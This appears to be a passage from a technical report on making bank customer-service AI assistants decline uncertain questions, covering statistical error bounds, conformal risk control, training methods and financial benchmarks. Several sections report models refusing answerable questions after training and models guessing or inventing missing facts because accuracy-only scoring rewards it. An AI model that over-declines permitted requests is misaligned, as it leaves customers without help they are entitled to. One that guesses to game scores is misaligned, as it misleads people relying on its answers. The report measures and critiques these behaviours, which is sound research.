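- 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05
- n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299

If the bank wants to allow one error, it has to add the chance of finding exactly one:

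- 0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473. The same calculation gives the other sample sizes.

| Wrong answers found | To show a rate below 2% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 236 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 313 | 628 | 6,294 |

At 60% coverage, a bank needs about 500 requests to obtain 299 released answers, and about 5,000 to obtain 2,995. If grading takes ten minutes per answer at $48 an hour, grading 2,995 answers costs about $24,000.

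Wang, Duan and colleagues also offer a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that is easier to calculate but can require far more data. To show an error rate below 1% when no errors are observed, this bound needs 14,979 released answers, while the Clopper–Pearson bound needs 299. For the low error ceilings that banks use, the Clopper–Pearson bound is well worth the extra calculation.

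The smallest sample is not always the best choice, because good systems often fail it. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 answers without a mistake. With 473 answers and one error allowed, its chance of passing rises to 32%. The bank has to choose the sample size before it starts. If it instead extends the sample to 473 whenever it finds one error in the first 299, the chance of passing a system with a 1% error rate rises from 5% to 7.6%.

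### Choosing the threshold on the same cases

The bound assumes the bank fixed the threshold before seeing the results. Suppose the bank instead tries 20 unrelated filters, each with a true error rate of exactly 1%, and grades 299 released answers from each. Any one filter has a 5% chance of showing no errors, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will. The bank would naturally pick that filter and report an error rate below 1% "with 95% confidence". Different thresholds on a single score release many of the same answers, so the distortion is smaller, but the 95% figure still doesn't hold.

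In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove that a published method can let the true error rate exceed the target. In their exact example, this happens when the method picks the loosest threshold that looks safe on the graded cases.

The simplest fix is to split the graded cases in half, as READY does, then choose the threshold on one half and calculate the bound on the other. If the threshold fails on the second half, the bank needs either new cases to test another threshold or a correction for the number of thresholds it tries.

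The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass equally among the candidate thresholds. With 100 candidates, each has to pass at 99.95% confidence, which takes 757 error-free answers instead of the 299 needed for a single threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also finds that its guarantees need a graded sample that is large relative to the number of settings tried, so a bank should compare only a few thresholds.

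Step 6 of the procedure uses fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the correction. *Learn then Test* (2021) proves that this method is valid if the bank sets the order in advance and stops at the first failure. The bank can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) applies the same idea to recommendations, starting with a small set and enlarging it until a test fails.

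The strictest threshold has to release enough answers to pass. With a 2% ceiling, it will fail if it releases fewer than 149, even if all of them are correct, and the sequence will end at the first step. The bank also must not skip a failed threshold to use a looser one that passes.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control offers a guarantee about the average error instead of a confidence level. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add one imaginary case with the worst possible result to the graded sample, then choose the least cautious setting that still meets the limit. If a threshold releases k wrong answers from n graded requests, and α is the limit on errors per request, the rule is:

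- (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 graded requests and a 1% limit, the bank can accept a threshold that releases nine wrong answers. The calculation adds one imaginary wrong answer, to allow for the worst the next request could be, and 10 / 1,001 is just under 1%. The proof treats the next request as equally likely to have been any of the 1,001, so its expected error is the average over all of them.

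The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, each with a new sample and a new threshold. In a test on medical images with a limit of 10%, the average error over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must therefore have exceeded 10%. A bank sets its threshold only once, so a high-confidence upper bound on the error rate is more useful. For nine errors in 1,000 requests, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 1.6%.

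The method also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the measured error. Errors per request meet this condition, because a stricter threshold can turn a wrong answer into a decline but cannot create a new error. Selective risk can rise, however. If two of 100 released answers are wrong and a stricter threshold withholds 20 of the correct ones, selective risk goes from 2% to 2.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their guarantee can fail by any amount for measures that can rise in this way.

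*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to selective risk by adding an allowance for how far the threshold moves when one case is removed from the sample. With 1,000 cases, a 2% ceiling and an average largest move of three places in the ranking, the allowance is about 0.6 percentage points. Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that this allowance must be divided by coverage. At 60% coverage it becomes about one percentage point, so a 2% target guarantees only that selective risk is at most about 3%.

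To meet the target itself, they use separate sets of data to propose thresholds, certify one as safe, loosen it slightly and test the result. The gain in coverage can be small. Suppose the certified threshold answers 60% of requests with a 1% error rate, and the target is 2%. With 2,000 further cases, under one of their rules, the bank can loosen the threshold only enough to answer at most 11 more of them, which adds about half a percentage point of coverage.

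### When new requests differ from the sample

Conformal risk control assumes the graded cases and the next request are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The Clopper–Pearson bound needs the stronger condition that cases are independent draws from the same mix of requests. Both assumptions fail if the graded cases come from a pilot with experienced staff but customers will use the assistant later. If 100 of the 299 answers rely on the same fee leaflet, the sample provides much less evidence than 299 independent answers would.

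Even a change of prompt can raise the error rate at a given threshold. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a threshold for the small model Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge with an error ceiling of 10%. When they changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate at the same threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67.4% to 36.0%. A more formal wording hardly changed the error rate. Since a bank cannot easily predict which edits matter, it should reset the threshold after any change to the prompt or model, and also watch for drift in live use.

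Grading errors also affect the threshold. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the grades at random, coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%. Most answers were right, so most flips marked correct answers as wrong, which made the threshold stricter. Graders who accept plausible but wrong figures would instead make an unsafe threshold look safe.

### When one threshold hides a failing group

Suppose an assistant releases 9,000 answers about current accounts, of which 45 are wrong, and 1,000 about mortgages, of which 120 are wrong. The overall error rate is 1.65%, which meets a 2% ceiling, but the error rate for mortgage answers is 12%. If mortgages grow to a fifth of the answers, the overall rate rises to 2.8%, even though the assistant has become no worse at either subject.

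Salem and colleagues measured a similar effect in July 2026. They set one threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% ceiling in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. Neither model exceeded it with a separate threshold for each difficulty level. The researchers had defined difficulty by each model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the problem. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials for Qwen and 36% for Llama.

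Their full method arranges groups in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within each subject. It sets a threshold for each group and applies a Bonferroni correction so that the guarantee covers all of them at once. The system first checks a request against the threshold for its most specific group. If the request fails, or the group has too little data, the system tries the broader group, whose threshold comes from the cases that the narrower groups left unanswered. The table shows the results on ARC-Challenge with the mix unchanged.

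| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group method | Trials above the ceiling, one threshold | Trials above the ceiling, group method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The single threshold failed in about 10% of trials, although the researchers had aimed for 5%. They attribute this to the small sample of about 586 questions, but picking the loosest of 100 thresholds that passed on the same cases could also have contributed.

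The group method cut Qwen's coverage by 37 percentage points, and answering fewer questions explains most of the method's safety. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until the model answered as few questions as it did under the group method, the worst group exceeded the ceiling in 1% of trials under either method. A bank could not copy that threshold, because the researchers found it by running the group method first. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, Qwen and Gemma made so many errors that no threshold could meet the ceiling, so they declined every question.

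The equal-coverage result may be less reassuring for a bank. Salem and colleagues grouped questions by the model's confidence, so a stricter threshold automatically removed most of the hard ones, but a bank would group requests by product. If the assistant is confidently wrong about mortgages because it has an outdated document, a stricter overall threshold might remove many good answers about current accounts before removing the bad ones about mortgages. The bank would need to set a separate threshold for mortgages or correct the document.

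Setting a separate threshold for each product group requires many more graded cases. To show an error rate below 1% in each of five groups, with 95% confidence in all five results together, a bank needs 459 error-free answers per group, or 2,295 in total. Salem and colleagues allowed groups with as few as 30 cases, which can work for a 10% error ceiling but is far too few for 1%. If an old savings product generates 20 answers a month, collecting even the 299 needed for 95% confidence in that group alone takes about 15 months. Until then, the bank could have staff handle those questions, or combine the product with others that share its terms and documents.

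In *CAP*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) train a system to choose a risk level for each request. The system met its target of including the right answer among its candidate answers 90% of the time. That guarantee covers average performance, so a bank would still have to check each product separately.

The same checks apply to groups of customers. For example, an assistant may make more errors when customers write in a second language, and this would not be visible in the overall error rate if those customers send few of the requests. A stricter threshold for that group would reduce errors but leave more questions unanswered. The bank should therefore compare both coverage and error rates between groups, and make sure that customers who receive more declines do not also wait longer for a person.

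## Training a model to decline

Training a model to decline changes the model itself, whereas a threshold only sorts the answers it already produces. The trained model declines more of the questions it would get wrong or gives its wrong answers lower confidence. Ordinary training and testing discourage declining because their scoring rewards guesses.

### Why ordinary scoring favours guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns none, so a model scores best by always answering. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper used this kind of grading.

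Developers also use such scores to choose between versions of a model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

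Some errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token. The model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but no pattern lets it work out a person's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exit fee on a discontinued savings account may be the same kind of fact. Later training can teach the model to decline such questions, but not if each decline lowers its score.

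### A scoring rule that rewards declining

Kalai and colleagues propose to set a confidence threshold t and score each reply as follows:

- right answer: +1
- decline: 0
- wrong answer: −t / (1 − t)

If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering pays when its expected score is above zero:

- p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0
- multiplying by 1 − t, p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0
- simplifying, p > t

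Chow's rule can be written as an exam scoring scheme that deducts t / (1 - t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence below which the model should decline. If declining costs a bank $12, a threshold of 0.9 suits it when a wrong answer costs $120, and 0.97 when a wrong answer costs $400. The penalty is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 points at the lower threshold and 0.97 / 0.03 = 32.3 points at the higher one.

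| Chance of being right | Expected score, t = 0.9 | Expected score, t = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | −0.50 | −4.00 |
| 90% | 0 | −2.33 |
| 95% | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| 97% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The rule reverses the ranking of the two assistants in the earlier example of 1,000 requests. The assistant that answers everything gets 844 right and 156 wrong, while the selective one gets 784 right and 16 wrong and declines 200. Plain accuracy ranks the first assistant higher. Under the rule, it scores −560 and the selective assistant scores 640 at t = 0.9. At t = 0.97, the scores are −4,200 and 267.

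Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state the penalty for an error, so that a model can guess when the penalty is small and decline when it is large. In 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four models that were then among the strongest: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored below zero, so it would have done better by declining every question.

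The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if it judges that the answers disagree. The safeguard cut errors, but it lowered GPT-5's score on plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of one point for an error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

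### Fine-tuning on questions the model gets wrong

Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of examples. An early way to use it for declining was R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced because earlier fine-tuning made models complete an answer whether or not they had the knowledge. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes two stages:

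1. Ask the model questions with known answers, and find those it gets wrong.
2. Build training examples in which the target reply to those questions is an expression such as "I don't know", then fine-tune the model on them.

The same work applies R-Tuning to models that read retrieved documents, as most banks' assistants do. It also tests a variant that includes documents in the training prompts and trains the model to answer correctly or refuse, depending on the model's knowledge.

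Zhang and colleagues found that the tuned model answered more of the questions it knew and declined more of those it didn't. But the labels are crude for a bank. If the model gets a question right nine times in ten, a single test will usually label the question as known, though a bank with a 97% threshold would want the model to decline it. The labels also go out of date. If the bank labels its questions before it adds a new fee leaflet, it may teach the model to decline questions that the leaflet answers.

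### Training the model to choose better

Later methods train the model on how well it selects which questions to answer. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Jha, 2023) reported an early version that adapts a model to evaluate its own answers. *SelectLLM* (Mao, Durand and colleagues, 2026), from Royal Bank of Canada's research lab, builds selection into fine-tuning. R-Tuning fixes the list of unknown questions before training, whereas SelectLLM optimises the model's performance on the questions it answers and balances that against how many it answers.

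Mao and colleagues report that SelectLLM significantly outperformed standard baselines on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and MedConceptsQA. None of these benchmarks covers finance, so although the method was developed in a bank's lab, the results don't show that it works on a bank's questions.

Luo and colleagues optimise the risk-coverage curve directly, in work accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a program rewards or penalises each one, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. Each training step runs as follows:

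1. The model answers 48 questions 32 times each and states its confidence every time, which gives a pool of 1,536 answers.
2. The program ranks the whole pool by confidence.
3. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong answer an equal penalty. Both grow with the answer's place in the ranking.
4. The program compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, then updates the model.

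In a large pool, the size of the reward or penalty is about −ln(1 − β), where β is the share of answers with lower confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.69 points if it ranks in the middle of the pool by confidence, and 2.30 if it ranks above 90% of the pool. The model therefore gains most by moving its errors down the ranking and its right answers up.

The researchers compared this with three baselines on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B: the untrained model, training that rewards only right answers, and training that also rewards calibrated confidence. The table shows results after training on HotPotQA, where the model must combine several facts to answer a question and some of the evidence is sometimes missing. The last column shows the average result on six other sets of questions on trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

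| Training | Accuracy on most confident 10% | Accuracy on most confident 50% | Calibration error | Accuracy on most confident 10%, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.57 | 59.1% |
| Right answers only | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.56 | 52.6% |
| Right answers and calibration | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.05 | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.24 | 62.0% |

Training for calibration gave by far the most accurate probabilities, but training for ranking was better for choosing which questions to answer. On new topics, rewarding only right answers made models worse at this than no training did. On the HotPotQA questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong, the stated confidence of the model rewarded only for right answers averaged 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. The averages for the model trained for ranking were 0.89 and 0.52, which leaves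 room for a threshold between them.

In a medical test, models declined almost every question and still did not reliably reach 75% accuracy. Luo and colleagues set that target for models that got 57% to 59% of questions from medical licensing exams right. They chose a threshold for answering on 1,272 questions and tested it on 1,273 others. The model trained on ranking got 78.9% of its answers right but answered only 3.0% of the questions. Eight of its 38 answers were wrong, and with so few answers the true error rate could be as high as about 35% at 95% confidence. The model trained for calibration answered 1.4% of the questions and missed the target, with 72.2% right.

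Luo and colleagues used no financial data. Their method also needs a program to check each answer, and they exclude open-ended replies and multi-turn conversations from its scope. A bank could use the method for figures it can look up, such as a loan balance, but not for explanations of a policy's wording.

### Unanswerable questions and reasoning models

Those methods mostly concern questions that have an answer. Many of a bank's declines are for questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as the one about the early repayment charge in the ambiguous Barclays offer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on such questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing context, false premises, unclear intent or no agreed answer. None of the datasets is devoted to finance.

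The researchers mainly measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined. No model was best on every dataset, and larger Llama models were barely better at declining than the smallest. The benchmark counts some replies with caveats as declines, so a model could get credit for declining when it gave a hedged figure, which a bank should grade as an answer. Another language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human labels 88% of the time.

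Training a model to reason at length before it answers made it decline less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Recall, the share of questions a model should decline that it did decline, was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its ability to decline stayed the same or got worse.

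Tülu 3, a series of open models, shows where in training this can happen, because its developers released a version after each stage. Fine-tuning on example replies and then on people's preferences improved declining for most kinds of question. The next stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check, reduced it. For questions with missing context, recall had already dropped sharply during the first stage, possibly because the examples included few such questions.

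These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest current ones may do better. Even so, a bank should not assume that a vendor's better reasoning model is also better at declining.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often had the information they needed to decline. They gave five open models mathematics problems that lacked a necessary fact or made no sense. The models sometimes invented the missing fact, and sometimes reasoned in circles until they ran out of tokens. When the researchers interrupted the circular reasoning and asked for an immediate answer, the models correctly declined in more than half of those cases. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier that read the models' internal activations could usually tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy.

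Liu and colleagues then used the classifier to monitor the reasoning and steer the model towards declining. Qwen3-14B declined 78.2% of the unanswerable problems, up from 54.2%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 66.6% to 65.0%. The method does not change the model's weights, but it requires access to the model's internal activations, which a bank rarely has when it uses a vendor's model over the internet.

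### Training on a single example

In November 2026, Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained models to decline with just one question. It asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call and gives the rate after the sixteenth minute, but not the rate before it. The training works as follows:

1. Make a frozen copy of the model, and give it a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and to abstain if it is not.
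2. Have the original model, without the instruction, attempt the payphone question 32 times.
3. At each token of each attempt, compare the original's probabilities for the next token with those of the instructed copy.
4. Adjust the original to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten updates.

The researchers supplied no answers or labels. They tested the trained model on 744 other questions in mathematics, history and science, 404 of which were unanswerable. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

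| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 questions | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
| Trained on the payphone question | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |

To check that the missing fact was what mattered, Li and Gu restored the sentence with the opening rate and trained on the complete question. The overall score was 66.1%, slightly below the original model's 66.9%.

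Before training, the model wrote in its reasoning that something was missing in nearly four-fifths of the unanswerable cases, but it still answered 42.7% of those. After training, that share fell to 4.5%. Classifiers that detected missing premises from the model's internal activations worked about as well before training as after. The training therefore seems to have changed how the model responded to missing premises without changing its ability to detect them.

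The training did not make the model refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and refusals of harmful ones rose from 93.8% to 98.4%.

The method has so far worked only on Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading vendors' models. It also requires a model that already responds to an instruction to abstain. Li and Gu expect it to miss subtle false statements that the model accepts even when instructed to abstain. It may help when a customer with two mortgages doesn't say which one they mean, but not when the model confidently misreads a fee table.

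### How training causes over-declining

Li and Gu measure over-declining as the share of answerable questions that the model declined, which rose from zero to 3.2% in the table. Kirichenko and colleagues measure precision, the share of declines that were justified, and find it generally high. Precision depends heavily on how many unanswerable questions the test includes, and these tests include far more than a bank would normally see.

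Suppose a bank receives 10,000 requests and 200 of them lack a necessary fact. If the version of Qwen3-4B trained on one example declined at the same rates as in Li and Gu's test, it would correctly decline 172 of the 200 but would also decline 314 of the 9,800 complete requests. About 35% of its declines would be justified, compared with 97% in the test.

The instruction alone would correctly decline 150 of the incomplete requests and wrongly decline about 59 complete ones. Training would correctly decline about 23 more incomplete requests, but it would also wrongly decline 255 more complete ones. If each decline costs $12 and the model would have answered those complete requests correctly, training is better than the instruction only when a wrong answer costs more than about $150. The rates are rough because 0.6% and 3.2% represent only two and eleven test questions.

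Over-declining can arise in several ways:

- A severe penalty comes before the model can tell its errors apart. If it is right 90% of the time and equally confident throughout, each answer earns −2.33 points on average at t = 0.97. The quickest way to raise its score is to decline everything.
- The training labels are wrong or out of date, as in the example of the fee leaflet.
- The training example encourages too much caution. When Li and Gu trained on two other incomplete questions from the middle of their ranking of possible examples, the model declined 6.5% and 6.8% of answerable questions.
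- Training goes on too long. Li and Gu found that further updates gradually made even the larger models decline more of the difficult science questions that had answers.

A model's overall score can also fall for reasons other than over-declining. The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-1.7B, reached an overall score of 80.4% after four updates and fell to 73.1% after ten. The final version declined only 0.3% of answerable questions, the same as the original, so most of the fall must have come from something other than the growing caution to which Li and Gu attribute it. The model may, for example, have started answering unanswerable questions again or failing to finish.

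Training a model to decline carries over to new topics. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that R-Tuning taught a general skill that worked on other tasks. Training on the payphone question, which involves only arithmetic, nearly tripled the share of unanswerable graduate-level science questions that Qwen3-4B declined, to 72.5%. Unwanted caution can carry over too. A bank that trains its assistant on incomplete mortgage questions should therefore check whether it has started to decline complete questions about cards and savings. Tests on general topics can't show this, so the bank needs both complete and incomplete financial questions.

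### Training or a threshold around a vendor's model

Many firms use a vendor's model that they cannot retrain, but they can still write its instructions and set a confidence threshold below which it declines. *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (2024) reports that, with outside controls of this kind, the error rate of Llama 3 405B fell by 30% when the system could decline 20% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The system needed only 50 or 100 graded examples to calibrate its confidence scores, but a bank would need many more to show that errors stay below a low limit.

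With a threshold, the bank can change the decline rate in minutes and set it separately for each product. But changing the threshold doesn't improve how the score ranks the answers, and that ranking may be good on one subject and poor on another. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy ranked the answers of the small model Llama 3.2 3B much better on trivia than on medical questions.

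Training can improve the ranking or make the model ask for a missing fact, but the bank gives up some control over how often the model declines. If a trained model declines too many questions before drafting an answer, loosening the threshold does not help because there are no drafts to release, and the bank must change the instructions or train the model again. The bank also needs access to the model's weights or a training service from the vendor, and has to test everything again after training.

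| | Threshold around an unchanged model | Training the model |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank needs | A confidence score and graded answers | Access to training, examples or a reward, and graded answers |
| Changing the decline rate | Move the threshold | Change the instructions or retrain |
| Main weakness | Cannot correct a poor ranking | Can cause over-declining on new topics |
| After a vendor's update | Still runs, but may release more errors | Stays with the old version; the bank must train the new one |

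A vendor's update can invalidate a threshold without any visible fault. In the earlier example of 2,000 graded requests, a threshold of 0.90 released 1,200 answers with a 1.0% error rate. Suppose the new version gives the same answers but raises every confidence score by 0.10. The same threshold would release the 1,500 answers that used to score at least 0.80. Coverage would rise from 60% to 75%, which would look like an improvement, but the error rate would rise to 1.6% and its upper bound to 2.2%, above the bank's 2% ceiling.

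A fine-tuned model does not change until the bank or the vendor replaces it. Before reusing the old training examples, the bank has to find out which questions the new model gets wrong, because the new model may correctly answer some that the old one was trained to decline. The payphone method would be quick to repeat on an open model, but the tests for over-declining would take as long as before.

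Most banks should therefore begin by instructing the model to decline incomplete questions, then add a threshold and measure the wrong answers that still get through. Training is worth considering if the bank controls the model and the model still gives right and wrong answers similar scores. Even then, the bank should keep a threshold, as Luo and colleagues did in their medical test, because a model that ranks its answers well still needs a cut-off for declining.

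## Testing on financial questions before release

Most public tests of financial knowledge contain only answerable questions and score a model on how many it gets right. An early one, FinanceBench (2023), became known for finding that GPT-4 Turbo with a document search tool answered wrongly or refused on 81% of 150 questions. A bank would want those two outcomes counted separately because they have very different consequences. Several newer tests examine refusals more directly, although some of their scores do not measure what they appear to.

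### Finding figures in company filings

The misread Bank of America figure from earlier comes from Filing-Evidence, a set of 1,000 questions that Nandula published in November 2026. The questions cover 90 annual and quarterly reports from 45 large US companies. Companies attach machine-readable tags to the figures in these reports, and Nandula used the tags as the answer key.

The model receives three pages with each question. One of them contains the figure in 875 cases, but in the other 125 none does, and the right reply is "not found". When the model gives a figure, it must include the value, its scale, the page and a word-for-word quote, which software checks against the page.

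Nandula tested ten open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Qwen3.5-9B did best, answering 82.7% of the answerable questions correctly, and OLMo-3-7B did worst, at 17.1%. Across all ten, accuracy was 79.2% for current-period figures in the main financial statements but only 41.4% for numbers in paragraphs of text. A bank that tests only on the main statements will therefore overestimate its assistant's accuracy.

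The table shows six of the models. The last column, calculated from Nandula's results, is the selective risk on answerable questions among answers that passed the checks.

| Model | Said "not found" when the figure was absent | Confident errors per 1,000 questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 100% | 105 | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.2% | 36 | 5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.2% | 77 | 12% |
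| OLMo-3-7B | 96.8% | 70 | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 92.8% | 151 | 23% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.6% | 117 | 18% |

Nemotron declined every question whose figure was absent, yet more than a fifth of its released answers to the other questions were wrong. Detecting a missing figure is a different skill from detecting a mistake. When a figure is absent, no line on the pages matches the request, which is a signal the model can use to decline. It usually lacks that signal when it misreads a figure, because it has found the right line.

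The Bank of America error happened as follows:

1. The question asks for the net change in derivatives for the nine months to 30 September 2025.
2. Qwen3.5-9B finds the right line, which has four figures in millions of dollars: −1,496, 636, −2,874 and 3,145.
3. The figures are probably for the third quarters of 2026 and 2025, then the first nine months of 2026 and 2025, because Nandula used each company's latest quarterly report. The correct answer is the last one.
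4. The model gives −2,874, which is probably the figure for 2026.

The answer is off by about $6 billion and has the wrong sign, but it passes every check because the quote is exact and contains the number. Qwen3.5-9B declined 124 of the 125 questions with absent figures, so a test of only those questions would have missed this weakness.

Across the ten models, 57% of confident errors had the right digits at the wrong scale, such as thousands instead of millions. In another 30%, the figure came from the right line but the wrong period or column. Nandula suggests making the model quote the column heading and the statement of units as well. Software could then compare the year in the heading with the year in the question.

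For some of the scale errors, declining may have been the right response. In 30 of the answerable questions, the page with the figure did not state the units. Unless another page supplied them, the model could not know whether 3,145 was in thousands or millions, but the test counted a decline as a failure. Leaving out these questions changes no model's accuracy by more than 2.3 percentage points. A bank that writes its own test should still check that each "answerable" question includes all the information needed to answer it.

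The quality of the questions also limits how finely the test can compare good models. An AI assistant reviewed samples of 100 questions, and 98 passed in the final round. If 2% of the full set is faulty, about 20 questions are faulty, which is more than the 16 confident errors in the best result.

### Retrying and reasoning

That best result came from Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning mode on. The worst was 167 confident errors per 1,000 questions, from Phi-4 with retries. When an answer failed a check, Nandula told the model which check had failed and let it try once more. Retrying raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it did not reduce confident errors for any model and significantly increased them for four. The software retries only answers that fail a check, so a retry cannot remove a confident error, which has already passed. It can add one if the model finds a line that happens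 to contain its wrong number.

Retrying added 204 right answers and 79 confident errors across the ten models, so about 28% of the extra answers were wrong. If a decline costs $12, releasing these answers is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs less than about $43. But Qwen3.5-9B gained 15 right answers and no confident errors, so a bank should test retries on its own model. Without that evidence, declining after a failed check is safer.

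Reasoning reduced confident errors for all five models that offered it, and significantly so in statistical terms for four. Confident errors fell from 112 to 56 for gpt-oss-20b and from 36 to 16 for Qwen3.5-9B. AbstentionBench found that reasoning made models decline less often, but its questions had no answer, whereas these errors concern figures that are on the page. Nandula gives the "not found" rates only for the plain version of the test, so a bank that turns reasoning on should check those rates again.

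With reasoning, the models also generated 8 to 67 times as much text. Qwen3.5-9B reached its length limit on 180 questions and gave no usable answer to 88 of them, which helped lower its accuracy to 74.6%. A bank should count a run that ends without an answer as a decline, since a person will have to take over.

### Questions with a missing premise

Customers often leave out a fact that the answer depends on. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models handle this, using 2,020 questions in English and Chinese based on study materials for investment and accounting exams. Of these, 1,178 are complete, and the other 842 had a premise removed, such as the accounting standard or the time period.

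Of the 15 models tested in English, 13 scored higher on the revised questions than on the originals, as did 10 of the 14 tested in Chinese, although the abstract reports "consistent performance drops" when key conditions are absent. In English, GPT-5.1-mini rose from 80.6% to 89.0%, and Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, rose from 54.1% to 83.7%.

This can happen because, according to an appendix, each revised question is still scored against the original answer. A model gets the point if it guesses that answer, even though the revised question no longer supports it. A model that correctly declined every revised question would score zero.

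One original question concerns a government bond whose yield will fall by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). The revised version omits the size of the fall and asks the model to choose it from 10, 20, 25 and 30. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 with a stated confidence of 85 and was marked correct, but a bank would count that reply as a confident error.

Some revised questions also seem to have a proper answer. One asks which extra fact someone would need to calculate a tax bill, and the correct option names it. Another asks at what level a partnership's profits are taxed under pass-through treatment, which is textbook knowledge. If many are like these, the revised questions may simply be easier than the originals.

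Dai and colleagues also ran a version that replaced the original answer with "none of the above", so models could no longer guess it. GPT-5.1-mini's score fell from 89.0% to 68.2% in English and from 68.5% to 30.6% in Chinese. On the bond question, it wrote that it could not answer and then chose 20. These drops are better evidence of guessing than the scores on the revised questions.

The results for three other models, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and DianJin-R1-32B, need checking. In each language, their scores on the two versions match to two decimal places. Dai and colleagues read such matches as a sign that a model treats "none of the above" like any other option. But six exact matches would be very unlikely by chance, and the same results may have gone into both tables.

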